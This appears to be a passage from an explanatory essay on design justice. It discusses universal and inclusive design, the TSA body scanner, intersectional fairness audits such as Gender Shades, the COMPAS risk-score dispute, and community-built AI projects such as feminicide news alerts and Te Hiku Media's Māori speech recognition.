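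Costanza-Chock complains in *Design Justice* that value-sensitive design proposes no particular values and never questions the position of the professional designer. The first complaint seems overstated, since freedom from bias is a value, and Friedman and Nissenbaum wanted to apply it across society. The second is stronger, because value-sensitive designers should consider the values of everyone with a stake in the system but need not give those people any power over it.

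Universal design comes from the disability movement. The architect Ronald Mace, who used a wheelchair, coined the term, and his centre at North Carolina State University defined it as making things "usable by all people, to the greatest extent possible". A typical example is a pedestrian crossing that makes a sound as well as showing a light, which helps blind people and anyone looking the other way.

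Design justice owes a great deal to this tradition, including its evidence that a movement can change how a whole profession works. But it doesn't share universal design's belief that one design can suit everybody. Costanza-Chock argues that every design favours some people, and that designers should admit this and favour those who are usually at a disadvantage. In the constructed example, a universal designer would probably choose B, which treats both groups alike. But if no version suited everyone, the designer couldn't work out whom to leave out from the definition's phrase "greatest extent possible".

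Inclusive design, as the Inclusive Design Research Centre in Toronto practises it, aims for "one size fits one". The centre treats disability as a mismatch between a person and a product, which anyone can experience in some circumstances. Because separate products for every group would cost too much, it recommends a shared core that people can adapt. If the company in the example built both versions and each user got whichever was faster for them, the average would fall to 10.2 seconds, lower than with either version alone, and nobody would take longer than 12 seconds. A designer who values efficiency should welcome this result, as long as the second version doesn't cost too much to maintain.

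Adapting a product to each person requires knowing what that person wants. Users can choose for themselves, but companies often prefer to infer their preferences by tracking them, and Costanza-Chock warns that such systems can extend surveillance. Inclusive design comes closest to design justice because it also encourages designing with a wide range of people. But it does not require companies to share control, so a company can adapt its product to each customer while its managers make every decision and keep all the profits. Costanza-Chock suggests applying design justice to both universal and inclusive design rather than abandoning them.

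### The cost in time and money

Defenders of efficiency can accept most of this and still object to the money and time it takes. Meetings, payments to participants, larger experiments and extra versions all cost money that a company could spend on something else. The report that Lee's studio made with First Nations youth took 14 months instead of four. Costanza-Chock accepts that each additional characteristic in a test adds complexity, and often time and cost. New methods also make existing tools and habits obsolete, and Costanza-Chock quotes the philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn, who called retooling "an extravagance to be reserved for the occasion that demands it".

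Delay can hurt the people design justice is meant to help. If an insurer spends an extra year consulting claimants, every claimant keeps using the old system for that year. A small charity may have to choose between consulting people thoroughly and serving more of them.

Part of the reply is that designs that look efficient also place burdens on other people. A company that counts only its own spending and its remaining users will underestimate the total burden of the cheaper design.

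Some of the extra spending also prevents later spending. Kohavi and colleagues cite the common estimate that finding an error in a plan is 10 to 100 times cheaper than changing a finished product. They use it to argue for early prototypes, but it applies equally to early conversations with the people affected. Denver's planners, for example, avoided paying for consumer classes that residents didn't need. These conversations save money only when they turn up a real mistake, which they won't always do.

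Costs can also fall as a practice becomes normal. According to *Design Justice*, standardisation steadily reduced the cost of making buildings, broadcasts and software accessible. Designers could reuse tested solutions instead of inventing their own. The economies of scale that favour an average user can therefore work for disabled people too, once a law or standard creates enough demand.

How much an institution loses by treating groups fairly may depend on how far ahead it looks. In *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, Jabbari and Wang (2026) studied a simplified case in which an institution repeatedly selects people and its choices change the population over time. Selecting fairly could lose the institution a lot in the short term, even when the groups were almost identical. In the long term, simple investment policies could eliminate the gap between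 groups with little loss. The model covers selection, not product design, and a company under pressure to show a profit this year may not be able to wait for the long-term result.

How much to spend on a design should depend on what people stand to lose and whether they can go elsewhere. An ordinary A/B test is probably enough to choose the colour of a button. The French company Carmat made an artificial heart that fitted 86% of men's chests but only 20% of women's. It said it had no plans for a version that would suit more women because developing one would take years and a significant investment. Even if Carmat was right about the cost, the women whom the device didn't fit would bear the consequences of that decision, presumably without having had a say in it.

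## Judging algorithmic systems by the principles

Software that fits some people badly is harder to spot than an artificial heart that a surgeon can see is too big for a patient's chest, but it may get those people searched at an airport or jailed for a night. An algorithmic system also includes the data behind the software and the institution that acts on the result, so a designer who applies the principles has to judge all three.

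### The airport body scanner

US airports scan passengers with millimetre waves to find objects under their clothes, including non-metallic ones. In *Design Justice, A.I., and Escape from the Matrix of Domination*, Costanza-Chock describes going through a scanner in Detroit in June 2017, on the way home from the Allied Media Conference. A Transportation Security Administration (TSA) officer looked at each passenger and pressed a blue button for male or a pink one for female. The machine then scanned the passenger's body and compared it with the standard for the selected gender. If any part differed too much, the software raised an alarm and marked that part in yellow on a generic outline of a person. An officer of the passenger's gender then searched the passenger by hand.

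The scanner would flag Costanza-Chock, a nonbinary trans person, whichever button the operator pressed, at the chest for male or the groin for female. This time it flagged the groin. A male officer announced "I'll do it!" and walked over, but a female colleague stopped him and asked which officer Costanza-Chock preferred, while people in the queue watched. Costanza-Chock preferred neither, but the procedure didn't allow that answer.

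Costanza-Chock attributes the alarm to a database of statistically normal male and female bodies. This is partly inference, because, according to Advocates for Trans Equality's *Know Your Rights*, TSA doesn't disclose how the software detects anomalies. The rest of the account is well supported. TSA's *Transgender/Non-Binary/Gender Nonconforming* confirms that the old software relied on "gender-specific inputs". *Aviation Security* (Sherman, 2023) is testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates federal agencies for Congress. It reports that officers in all 12 of the GAO's discussion groups had seen the machines alarm frequently on certain passengers, including trans people, people in religious headwear and Black women with heavy braids. When the news organisation ProPublica investigated searches of trans travellers, most of the incidents it reviewed had started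 with a scanner alarm.

### Applying the principles to the checkpoint

Principle 2 would put these passengers at the centre of the design. Costanza-Chock writes that most trans people know the scanner is built for two kinds of body, while most other people don't. Under principle 6 that counts as knowledge about the machine, and the officers' accounts support this. But everyone on a plane is also directly affected by what the scanner misses, since a bomb would kill them. Principle 2 gives a designer no way to weigh a small chance of catastrophe for everybody against near-certain humiliation for a few. Outsiders can't easily weigh them either, because TSA keeps its detection standards secret, including the rate of false alarms it accepts.

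Some officers told the GAO that the extra searches weren't discrimination, because anything that differs from the standard algorithm sets off an alarm, whatever the passenger's race or religion. That is no defence under principle 3, because a machine can apply one standard to everybody and still send the same people for a search every time they fly. A representative of the Sikh Coalition told Congress that turbans virtually guarantee extra screening. Other passengers repeatedly see supposedly neutral technology pick out Sikhs, which reinforces the stereotype that they are a threat.

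TSA consults outside groups through its Disability and Multicultural Coalition, which has over 400 member organisations and meets every quarter. Of the seven outside organisations GAO interviewed, three described the responsible staff as receptive and four said TSA had made no meaningful changes to address their long-standing concerns. This is consultation, the fourth rung of Arnstein's ladder. The accountable process in principle 4 would also require complaints to have an effect. GAO's *Aviation Security* found that passengers often didn't know how to complain about discrimination, and that TSA couldn't count how many of the complaints it received had merit. Community control, which principle 8 calls for, is hard to imagine at a checkpoint with secret standards.

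A designer following principle 10 would look at what already works at the checkpoint. According to TSA, passengers who can't hold their arms above their heads go through a metal detector instead of the scanner. Members of the PreCheck programme, who pay a fee and give their fingerprints to join, often do too. TSA could perhaps offer the same option to trans passengers whom the scanner always flags. But a metal detector won't find a plastic explosive, and passengers outside PreCheck haven't gone through its checks.

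### What TSA changed

In March 2022 the TSA announced new scanner software without the male and female buttons (TSA, 2022). Congress had given the agency $18.6 million for the work, and the agency credited "close partnership with community stakeholders". By June 2023 the software was running at about 340 airports, and officers there no longer had to guess a passenger's gender before a scan.

TSA reports that the update halved the false alarm rate. It had forecast the same reduction before installing the software, which would be a reason for suspicion if the pat-down figures didn't support it. About 52% of passengers received a pat-down in 2022, compared with 25% to 27% at some 20 airports that TSA checked in May and June 2023. Defense Daily's *New Algorithm To Lower False Alarms In Body Scanners Is Effective* reports that an official also told a House subcommittee that the new software detects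 threats better. If so, many of the old alarms were errors that hadn't made passengers safer.

None of these figures measures what happened to trans passengers. Suppose they make up 1% of travellers, and 90% of them received a pat-down both before and after the update. If the rate for everybody else fell from 52% to 26%, the overall rate would now be 26.6%, which is within the range TSA reported. The average could therefore have halved without helping the people who had complained most. The update probably did help them somewhat, since an officer can no longer press the wrong button. But a single model of the body can still flag unusual bodies, and chest binders and prostheses can still set off alarms.

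In 2022, the GAO asked TSA to collect data on who is sent for extra screening and to assess whether its practices comply with its own rules against discrimination. Both recommendations were still open in October 2023. By then, TSA had introduced a form that records the cause of an alarm and whether the passenger uses a wheelchair or covers their head, but the GAO doesn't list gender among the items on the form.

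The rules for the search became stricter in 2025, after President Trump issued an executive order recognising only two, unchangeable sexes. TSA barred trans officers from patting down passengers that February. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS promulgates final rule to replace "gender" with "sex" in TSA regulations* (2025) records the matching change of wording that May. According to internal documents described in Associated Press' *Lawsuit challenges TSA's ban on transgender officers conducting pat-downs* (2025), officers must judge a passenger's sex by appearance and accept a correction. If a passenger says they are neither male nor female, the officer must reply that someone "of the same sex" has to do the search. Costanza-Chock would have the same problem today as in 2017.

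Danielle Mittereder, a trans officer at Dulles airport near Washington, is suing over the ban. Her *First Amended Complaint* (2026) alleges that female officers, who are already outnumbered, have to leave other work to do her pat-downs, and that a woman in a wheelchair had to wait while a colleague found someone else. It also alleges that TSA forbade "Gender X" on its forms. The Department of Homeland Security, which runs TSA, says the policy protects travellers' comfort and safety.

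Advocates' accounts were mixed. Transgender Law Center's *Traveling While Trans* (2026) advised in June that TSA had made no recent policy change telling officers to scrutinise gender markers, but Human Rights Campaign's *Passports & Travel* (2026) had noted in April that trans travellers were reporting more scrutiny at airports and borders. The software has therefore improved for passengers generally, and probably for trans passengers too, while the institution that uses it has become less willing to recognise trans passengers.

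### Comparing error rates between groups

Auditors usually test an algorithmic system for fairness by comparing its errors across groups. At the airport, the false positive rate for a group g is the share of its harmless passengers whom the scanner flags. This equals FP_g / (FP_g + TN_g), where FP_g is the number of harmless passengers flagged and TN_g the number let through. The false negative rate is the share of the group's dangerous passengers whom the scanner misses. A system satisfies equalised odds, a fairness standard, if both rates are the same for every group.

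The result depends on which groups the auditor compares. Suppose a system screens four groups, each with 1,000 harmless people, and has these false positive rates:

| | Women | Men | Women and men together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 30% | 10% | 20% |
| White | 10% | 30% | 20% |
| Black and white together | 20% | 20% | 20% |

A system can wrongly flag Black women three times as often as Black men and still pass separate audits by race and gender. For example, the race audit might find that the rate of wrongful flags is 20% for both Black and white people, and the gender audit might find the same rate for both women and men. Kearns, Neel and colleagues called this problem fairness gerrymandering in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (2018).

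Errors seldom cancel out this neatly in practice, but the example shows that separate checks by race and gender can't replace a check on the combinations, which is why Costanza-Chock wants intersectional audits to become the norm. Such an audit would also reveal that white men fare just as badly as Black women in the table. Design justice is also concerned with the consequences of errors, which the rates don't measure. Equal rates can still produce unequal harm if a false alarm means a minute's delay for one group and questioning by immigration officers for another.

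Small groups are as much of a problem here as in A/B tests. If a group has 100 harmless people and its real false positive rate is 10%, the measured rate will commonly fall anywhere from 4% to 16% by chance. An auditor would notice a group at 30% but not one at 12%.

Crenshaw describes a case against Hughes Helicopters in which the court would not accept a Black woman as a representative of all women. In another case, against a pharmaceutical company, the court awarded damages to Black women but refused to extend them to all Black workers. Crenshaw points out that plaintiffs who were allowed to use only figures for Black women could have made strong claims with figures for all women, all Black people, or both. These cases suggest that auditors should report results for broad groups, such as all women and all Black people, as well as for subgroups such as Black women, because a harm may be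 visible at only one level.

Intersectional audits can also repeat a mistake in the design being audited. If the records list every passenger as male or female, dividing passengers further by race still leaves no category for Costanza-Chock, who is nonbinary.

### Gender Shades and later audits

The best-known intersectional audit is *Gender Shades* (2018), by the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They tested three commercial products that guessed a person's gender from a photograph. Existing collections of faces consisted mostly of lighter-skinned people, so they assembled a new one from 1,270 photographs of members of parliament in three African and three European countries. They then compared how often each product got the gender wrong:

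| Product | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |

Face++ shows most clearly why it matters to examine skin colour and gender together. It was about equally accurate for darker- and lighter-skinned men, so an audit of men alone would have found no problem with skin colour. Its average error rate for all women was about 21%, well below the 34.5% for darker-skinned women.

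Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test about a year later in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 17% at IBM and 4.1% at Face++. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of about 31% and 22% for the same group. Public criticism probably pushed the first three companies to improve, though a comparison of five companies can't prove it.

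These figures are old and don't describe current products. Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would withdraw its gender-guessing feature. Design justice offers a reason to welcome this decision, because even a perfect score on the test would mean only that the software sorted everybody correctly into two categories. More accurate face analysis can also make surveillance more effective, including surveillance of the people whom earlier versions failed to recognise.

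Audits by group have since become more common, and some are compulsory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software and publishes error rates by characteristics such as sex, age and region of birth. Since 2023, New York City has required yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, with results for combinations of sex and race or ethnicity. However, an auditor may leave out categories that make up less than 2% of the data, which can exclude groups that an intersectional audit should find. The required figures show how often the tool selects people from each group, but not whether it selects the right ones. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) found audit reports from only 18 of 391 employers. The others may not have been breaking the law, because employers have a lot of discretion over whether it applies to them.

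### Who carries out the audit

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini catalogued 438 individuals and 189 organisations involved in algorithmic audits or closely related work, surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended that the law require independent audits against clear standards, that auditors disclose the main findings, and that people be told when an algorithm is making a decision about them.

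They also recommended that audits directly involve the people most likely to be harmed, and that there be a standard way to report harm. The first recommendation applies principle 2 to the audit itself. An auditor working alone might compare the scanner's false alarms by race and sex. Trans passengers would probably also want the auditor to look at who does the search and whether it happens in public, which error rates don't measure. The study shows what people in the field do and what they think would help, but it didn't test whether audits find more problems when harmed people take part.

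An auditor's independence matters as well. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that in other industries, auditors have been compromised because the organisation under audit chose, paid or employed them. Outside auditors avoid this conflict but struggle to get access. Buolamwini and Gebru could audit face analysis products because anybody could send photographs to them, but nobody outside the government can test an airport scanner this way.

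*Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) describes audits by researchers and civil society as vital in Europe, in addition to the checks that the EU's AI Act requires. *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024) warns that traditional auditing firms, standards bodies and venture capital are already shaping the algorithm auditing business. These companies may well be competent, but they have little reason to recommend that a client abandon its product.

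### The dispute over risk scores

Courts in many US states use scores that estimate how likely a defendant is to be arrested again or to miss a court date. Judges may consult them when deciding whom to release before trial or how long a sentence should be. In 2016, Angwin, Larson and colleagues examined one of these scores, COMPAS, in ProPublica's *Machine Bias*. They obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was charged with a new crime in the next two years.

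COMPAS made two kinds of error, and both favoured white defendants. Among people who weren't charged again, it had rated 45% of Black defendants as higher risk, compared with 23% of white defendants. Among those who were charged again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants as lower risk, compared with 48% of white defendants.

Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. A judge who sees a high score wants to know how likely the defendant is to reoffend. Among those with higher scores, 63% of Black defendants and 59% of white defendants reoffended, so a high score indicated roughly the same risk for both groups.

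Both sides had their figures right. The two tests conflict whenever one group has a higher rate of new charges than the other, as a constructed example with 1,000 people in each group shows:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Charged again | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk | 500 | 300 |
| Rated high risk and charged again | 300 | 180 |
| Rated high risk but not charged again | 200 | 120 |
| False positive rate | 200 of 500, or 40% | 120 of 700, or 17% |

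In both groups, 60% of high scores are right, and 60% of the people who are charged again had a high score. Yet a person in group A who is not charged again is more than twice as likely to have had a high score as one in the other group. Chouldechova gave the general formula in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017). If p is the share of a group that is charged again, v the share of high scores that are right, and m the share of people charged again who did not get a high score, the false positive rate is p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × (1 − m). When p differs between groups, v, m and the false positive rate can't all be the same in both groups unless the score never makes at least one kind of mistake.

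Choosing between the tests therefore means choosing who should bear the errors. Northpointe's test suits a judge who has to act on a score. ProPublica's test gives priority to the defendant who would not have reoffended, which is closer to principle 2. Better software can reduce the errors but can't remove the conflict between the tests while the rates differ.

### Would a fairer score make the courts fairer?

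Many opponents of risk scores think the data behind them matters more than their error rates. The scores are based on arrests and charges, which depend on where the police look as well as on who commits crimes. A neighbourhood with more patrols will have more arrests for the same behaviour, and its residents will get higher scores. Even if the scores predict arrests accurately, courts that rely on them could detain people partly because the police had watched them more closely. In 2018, more than a hundred civil rights and community organisations issued a joint statement opposing the use of these scores before trial.

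Even with an unbiased score, a court must still decide how to respond to it. If a defendant has a high risk of missing a hearing, a judge could provide a reminder and a bus ticket, or jail the defendant. If jail is the wrong response, a fairer score only distributes the injustice more evenly. Hollanek, Pi and colleagues (2025), in *The EU AI Act in Development Practice*, make the general point that a system can be harmful even when it is free of error and bias.

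Defenders reply that without a score, judges will still make predictions, but less consistently and with no record that anyone can audit. There is evidence for this. In *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions* (2018), Arnold, Dobbie and Yang found bias against Black defendants in Miami and Philadelphia. For *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained an algorithm on New York City cases. In their simulation, it could cut the number of defendants in jail by up to 42% without increasing failures to appear in court, or cut those failures by up to 25% without jailing more people. It could reduce racial disparities at the same time.

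But those are simulated courts in which judges do what the algorithm recommends. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac studied what happened when Virginia gave judges risk scores for sentencing. Sentences got longer for people with high scores and shorter for people with low scores, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges often went easier on young defendants because they considered them less to blame, even though the score rated them as high risk. Judges also relied on the scores less over time. In Kentucky, Stevenson's *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) found that a law requiring judges to consider risk scores in bail decisions led to only a small increase in releases, which faded as judges returned to their old habits.

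The evidence suggests that a good score can predict better than a judge, but that giving judges the score changes much less than either side expects. It therefore gives no strong reason to think that either adopting or abolishing scores would by itself make courts fairer.

The design of the rest of the system seems to matter more. New Jersey introduced a risk score in 2017 and also nearly stopped using cash bail. Its pretrial jail population fell by 44% between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, though part of that fall came before the new law took effect. Black people still made up about 54% of the people in its jails in 2018, the same share as in 2012. The reform kept thousands of people out of jail, which matters more to them than their group's share of the jail population, but it didn't reduce the disparity.

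Principle 10 points to a simpler option, reminding people of their court dates. Fishbane, Ouss and Shah found in *Behavioral Nudges Reduce Failure to Appear for Court* (2020) that text-message reminders reduced missed hearings in New York City by 21%. That is close to the best result of the simulated algorithm, and it required jailing no one. The reminders went to people with summonses for minor offences, so they might work less well for people facing serious charges. Still, a court should try reminders before buying a risk score.

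### Deciding not to build a system

Refusal is the decision that a system should not be built or used at all, even if it could be made to work well. It follows from combining principle 1, which opposes oppressive systems, with the search for alternatives in principle 10. Refusal is hard to fit into ordinary development because a team normally starts by assuming it will build something.

Hollanek and colleagues tried to do this with a toolkit for companies whose products count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. The Act sets rules for building such systems, and the toolkit adds a requirement to show that they are needed. A team has to define the problem and say whether injustice contributes to it, explain what AI would add, compare AI with the best existing methods, technical or not, and answer criticism of similar systems. The team describes the intended use, which the Act requires, only after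 these steps. At the third step, a court considering a risk score would have to compare it with text reminders.

The toolkit also tells companies that affected people have a legitimate right to reject an AI system. It gives examples of "exit doors", such as a company that decided not to make a recommendation engine for a gambling product. For projects that go ahead, it distinguishes between consulting people, giving them influence over the product, and letting them shape its purpose through a long-term partnership, and it advises companies to pay participants for their time. The Act makes this kind of participation voluntary. It lets people complain to a regulator but doesn't guarantee them compensation, so the toolkit adds a procedure for complaining to the company directly and seeking redress.

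This is probably the most practical translation of the principles into a compliance process. But the company still decides whether to use the exit, and it may have investors waiting for the product. Hollanek and colleagues acknowledge that practitioners rarely use ethics toolkits. They developed theirs with product managers and engineers so that it would be used, but left the results of user testing for later publications.

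Outsiders can sometimes force an agency to abandon a system. The Department of Homeland Security invited bids for software that would use social media to predict who would be a good or bad immigrant. After civil liberties and immigrant rights groups protested, it announced that the system was beyond "present day capabilities". Costanza-Chock recounts that the department then planned to hire 180 people to monitor the accounts of about 100,000 immigrants by hand. Stopping an unreliable algorithm was worthwhile, but the protests did not stop the surveillance.

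The people who write the software can also refuse to build it. In 2018 technology workers used the hashtag #TechWontBuildIt to protest against contracts with the military, the police and immigration authorities. Costanza-Chock starts from this protest in the closing chapter of *Design Justice*, "From #TechWontBuildIt to #DesignJustice". In the best-known case, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, which used AI to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google did not renew the contract and promised not to design AI for weapons. Microsoft employees protested against their company's work for the immigration enforcement agency, but Microsoft kept the contract.

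Employees have power because a company needs their labour, but they usually aren't the people the system will be used on. Engineers who refuse to build a system can therefore protect those people without giving them any say, and the protection may not last. The Pentagon continued Project Maven with other contractors after Google left, and in February 2025 Google dropped its promise not to build AI for weapons.

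## Data and AI systems built with or by the people affected

People with good reason to distrust algorithms sometimes want their own. Activists in the Americas use machine learning to find news reports of murdered women, a Māori broadcaster developed software to transcribe its elders' speech, and a Brazilian non-profit trained a model to gather evidence for a lawsuit over online abuse. These projects show what people can achieve when they use commitments like those in the principles to build systems as well as to criticise them. The evidence is indirect, because the teams mostly came to those commitments in other ways rather than by setting out to apply the ten principles.

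### Finding news of murdered women

Feminicide is the killing of women because of their gender. Many Latin American activists prefer the word to "femicide" because it draws attention to governments that let the killings continue. Official figures are often incomplete or hard to get, so activists keep their own. *Data Justice Stories* (2022) describes a database of killings in Mexico since 2016. An activist and geophysicist compiled it from press reports, and it revealed undercounting in the official statistics. *Participatory Machine Learning Models in Feminicide News Alert Detection* (Dogan, 2022) reports that more than 150 groups around the world do similar work.

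Recording feminicides is slow and distressing. Activists search the news, read one account of a violent death after another, and copy the details into a spreadsheet. Data Against Feminicide, a project of academics and activists, interviewed ten groups about how they did this and then designed tools with two of them. One of its members, Helena Suárez Val, has monitored killings in Uruguay for more than ten years.

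The researchers first imagined a system that would automatically find cases, verify them and enter them in the database. The activists objected. Catherine D'Ignazio of MIT's Data + Feminism Lab told MIT News that the activists saw bearing witness as an important part of the work, and the emotional burden as central to it. The software therefore only suggests articles, and a person decides whether each death counts as a feminicide.

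In *News as Data for Activists*, Bhargava, Suresh and colleagues explain how the alerts work. Each day the system collects stories that match a group's keywords and region from services covering tens of thousands of news sources. A classifier, a model that sorts items into categories, scores each story for how likely it is to describe a feminicide. The system discards stories that score below a threshold, normally 0.75. Activists found it exhausting to read about the same killing repeatedly, so the system uses headlines, dates, and the names and ages in the text to group stories that seem to be about the same death. It then emails the activist group a list of links.

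The classifier leaves far fewer stories to read. About 15,000 stories a day match the search terms of Women Count USA, which records killings across the United States, and the classifier keeps 0.94% of them, or about 140. For Mumalá, a group in Argentina, it keeps 9% of roughly 800 stories, or about 70.

The pilot version used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to estimate from an article's words how likely it was to be relevant. The English and Spanish models were each trained on about 400 hand-labelled articles. Dogan reports that on 74 further articles the pilot model classified 81% correctly and caught 93% of the relevant ones. That balance suits the task because activists can delete irrelevant stories themselves but have no way to notice relevant ones the model leaves out.

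### The groups the first model failed

Seven groups, four in the United States and three in Latin America, tried the tools for eight weeks in spring 2021. Those that tracked all feminicides in a region found several cases a week through the alerts, including some they would otherwise have missed. Dawn Wilcox of Women Count USA reported 38 cases in one week.

The other three groups tracked killings of Black or Indigenous women in the United States. Sometimes they received no relevant articles, and sometimes so many irrelevant ones that the alerts cost them time. Every week the researchers asked users whether the tools had made finding and recording cases easier or less taxing, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

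| What the group tracked | Average answer |
|---|---|
| Missing and murdered Indigenous women and girls | 2.55 |
| Black women who died in incidents involving police officers | 2.75 |
| Killings of Black women | 2.83 |
| All feminicides in a region (four groups) | 3.86 |

Buolamwini and Gebru found the same kind of failure in commercial face analysis, but here the developers had worked with activists from the start. Dogan concludes that participation can't fully prevent it. The training articles may have included too few deaths of Black and Indigenous women. News reports also often leave out a victim's race or misgender trans victims, so the text may lack the necessary information.

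The team responded by going back to the groups. *Towards Intersectional Feminist and Participatory ML* (Suresh, Movva and colleagues, 2022) describes collecting new articles to target the models' weaknesses and building models around particular identities instead of the statistical majority. To find cases of women killed by police, one model first identifies articles about police violence. A second, trained only on such articles, then identifies those that report feminicides. Bhargava and colleagues report that in early evaluations the specialised models returned a much higher share of relevant stories.

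Nobody has measured how many more deaths activists record with the alerts than without them, so the evidence for the system is mostly what a small number of users reported. The largest remaining gap is in the source material rather than the model. Many Black and Indigenous news outlets publish through Facebook, text-message groups or PDFs, which the system can't collect, and some deaths never make the news.

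Control is the project's weakest point. The alerts run on servers that belong to the research team at MIT and Northeastern University. When Media Cloud, one of the main news sources, had long outages in late 2021 and early 2022, the system sent no alerts for more than three months and many people stopped using it. Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the project inside universities raises unresolved questions about who should own and govern it.

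The service has grown since then. Data Against Feminicide's user guide lists four languages, including Swahili. Users can choose their own search terms and mark stories to help improve the model. The guide warns that the classifiers may miss forms of feminicide that are rare in the regions where the training articles came from. Queen Mary University of London's *Data activism against feminicide* describes the tools as free for anyone who collects such data. Northeastern University's project page also mentions groups that track mass shootings, anti-trans violence and the criminalisation of pregnancy. The alerts supplied articles for a workshop the team held in December 2024.

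If the universities closed the service, activists would lose the alerts but keep their databases and methods. Unlike the council's app for hospital lifts, the alerts support existing work without replacing it. This is a good example of principle 10, though the project itself follows data feminism, D'Ignazio and Lauren Klein's principles for working with data in ways that take structural inequality seriously.

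### Labelling the news together

The same network has since moved from finding reports of killings to judging how journalists write them. Many articles blame the victim or treat the murder as a freak event, and activists wondered whether software could help newsrooms do better. Such software needs examples that people have labelled as good or bad practice. Companies usually buy these labels from anonymous workers, who follow instructions they can't change.

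For *Reimagining Data Work* (Gao, Cruxên and colleagues, 2026), 79 activists, journalists and researchers from 35 countries helped decide what the labels should be, as well as applying them, between December 2024 and October 2025. The study has a direct but modest link to design justice. It cites Costanza-Chock's book as one of several influences on its workshops, and takes three of its guiding principles from data feminism.

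The researchers drafted a first list of good and bad reporting practices from existing guidelines. The good ones included active sentences that present the killer as responsible, such as "he killed his wife", and the bad ones included quoting a neighbour who calls him a good father. At the first workshop, 50 people tried the list on real articles in English, Spanish and Portuguese. Participants pointed out that photographs can do as much harm as text, and that Spanish-language reports often use passive sentences to excuse the perpetrator. One group found six problems in an article that the facilitators thought they had finished labelling.

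The English list gave "passionate outburst" as an example of sensational language, but the Spanish translation was "crimen pasional", a phrase that people have long used to excuse these murders. Participants disagreed over whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. Naming the victim is contested too. Some news organisations think it honours her, Korean media usually avoid it to protect the family's privacy, and naming the dead is taboo for the Apache and some Aboriginal peoples.

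One list for the whole world was therefore unrealistic, and the team held separate workshops in Spanish, with 31 people, and English, with 14. The Spanish speakers, mostly from Latin America, reached what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", an agreement good enough to build something for one particular context. They noticed, for example, that in the Caribbean a mention of "machete blows" can mark the people involved as poor. The English speakers, from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found it much harder to agree on a common list. An Egyptian participant warned that English-language reports in her region tend to be more progressive than Arabic ones, so a dataset in English would give a false picture.

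Afterwards, 28 people labelled articles on their own, averaging 15.5 each. They received $40, and those who labelled more articles received a further $50 to $150. The first of the earlier workshops had paid nothing, and the others had paid $60, or $100 for helping to run a discussion. The researchers set these rates without consulting the participants, because they thought it unfair to ask people about something that budgets and university rules had largely settled. Their reason was considerate, but it also shows how much of a project an institution may decide before anyone else joins. Some payments arrived late, and researchers had to advance the money.

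Participants gave warm feedback, but the organisers collected it themselves and accept that people may have held back complaints. The process took most of a year, whereas a small team could have written the list alone and bought the labels within a week. The researchers are still deciding whether they can manage a second workshop in Portuguese.

The project has not yet produced a tool, and it may never do so. Participants worried that AI would make stories more alike, take the humanity out of the writing or introduce false information. One hoped that people would learn so much from making the dataset that "the AI system itself may ultimately be unnecessary". The researchers are experimenting with technical uses of the data while leaving open whether an AI system is needed. Few AI projects keep the option of stopping open for so long, although this is easier without investors expecting a product.

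### Systems in a community's own hands

Te Hiku Media, a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that belongs to five Māori tribes, has much firmer control over its technology. It held decades of recordings of native Māori speakers and wanted to transcribe them for people learning the language. In 2018 it ran a competition in which about 2,500 people read phrases aloud, producing more than 300 hours of labelled speech in ten days. Te Hiku trained a speech recognition system on these recordings, at first with open-source software from Mozilla. In 2024 the chipmaker Nvidia, whose tools the broadcaster had adopted, reported that the system was 92% accurate for Māori and 82% accurate for speech that mixes Māori and English.

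The broadcaster Te Hiku shares its data under the Kaitiakitanga licence, named after a Māori concept of guardianship. It regards itself as caring for the data on behalf of the people it came from, rather than owning it. Anyone else needs permission to use the data, and the benefits should go back to those people. The licence goes further than the principles, which do not cover data, and it comes from Māori ideas about authority rather than from design justice.

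The licence also differs from the usual open-source licence, which lets anybody reuse the work. Te Hiku reasons that large companies are best placed to profit from open data, so openness would mostly help them sell Māori people their own language. The drawback is that well-meaning researchers and small Māori businesses also have to ask permission first.

Brasil de Fato (2026) reports that the Brazilian non-profit Código Não Binário wanted to analyse a wave of hateful comments without making its staff read all of them. People classified 2,000 comments by hand and trained a model to sort the rest, and the resulting report became the basis of a lawsuit. The model, TybyrIA, is named after Tybyra of Maranhão, who is thought to be the first documented victim of anti-LGBT+ violence in colonial Brazil. Anyone can download it free from the organisation's website.

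People who receive this kind of abuse are likely to recognise coded insults that an outsider would miss. But a defendant in court could object that the people who felt insulted also decided what counted as an insult. An independent check of a sample of the labels would help to answer that objection.

Both organisations already had staff, a legal identity and technical skill. Communities that lack these usually work through an intermediary. Meedan's *Tracking gender-based violence in the Larger World* (2026), for example, describes the technology non-profit's work with partners in Jordan, Kenya and West Africa on data for detecting online abuse of women. The partners contribute knowledge of what abuse looks like in their communities, and Meedan builds the datasets and classifiers.

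### Voting on an algorithm for sharing food

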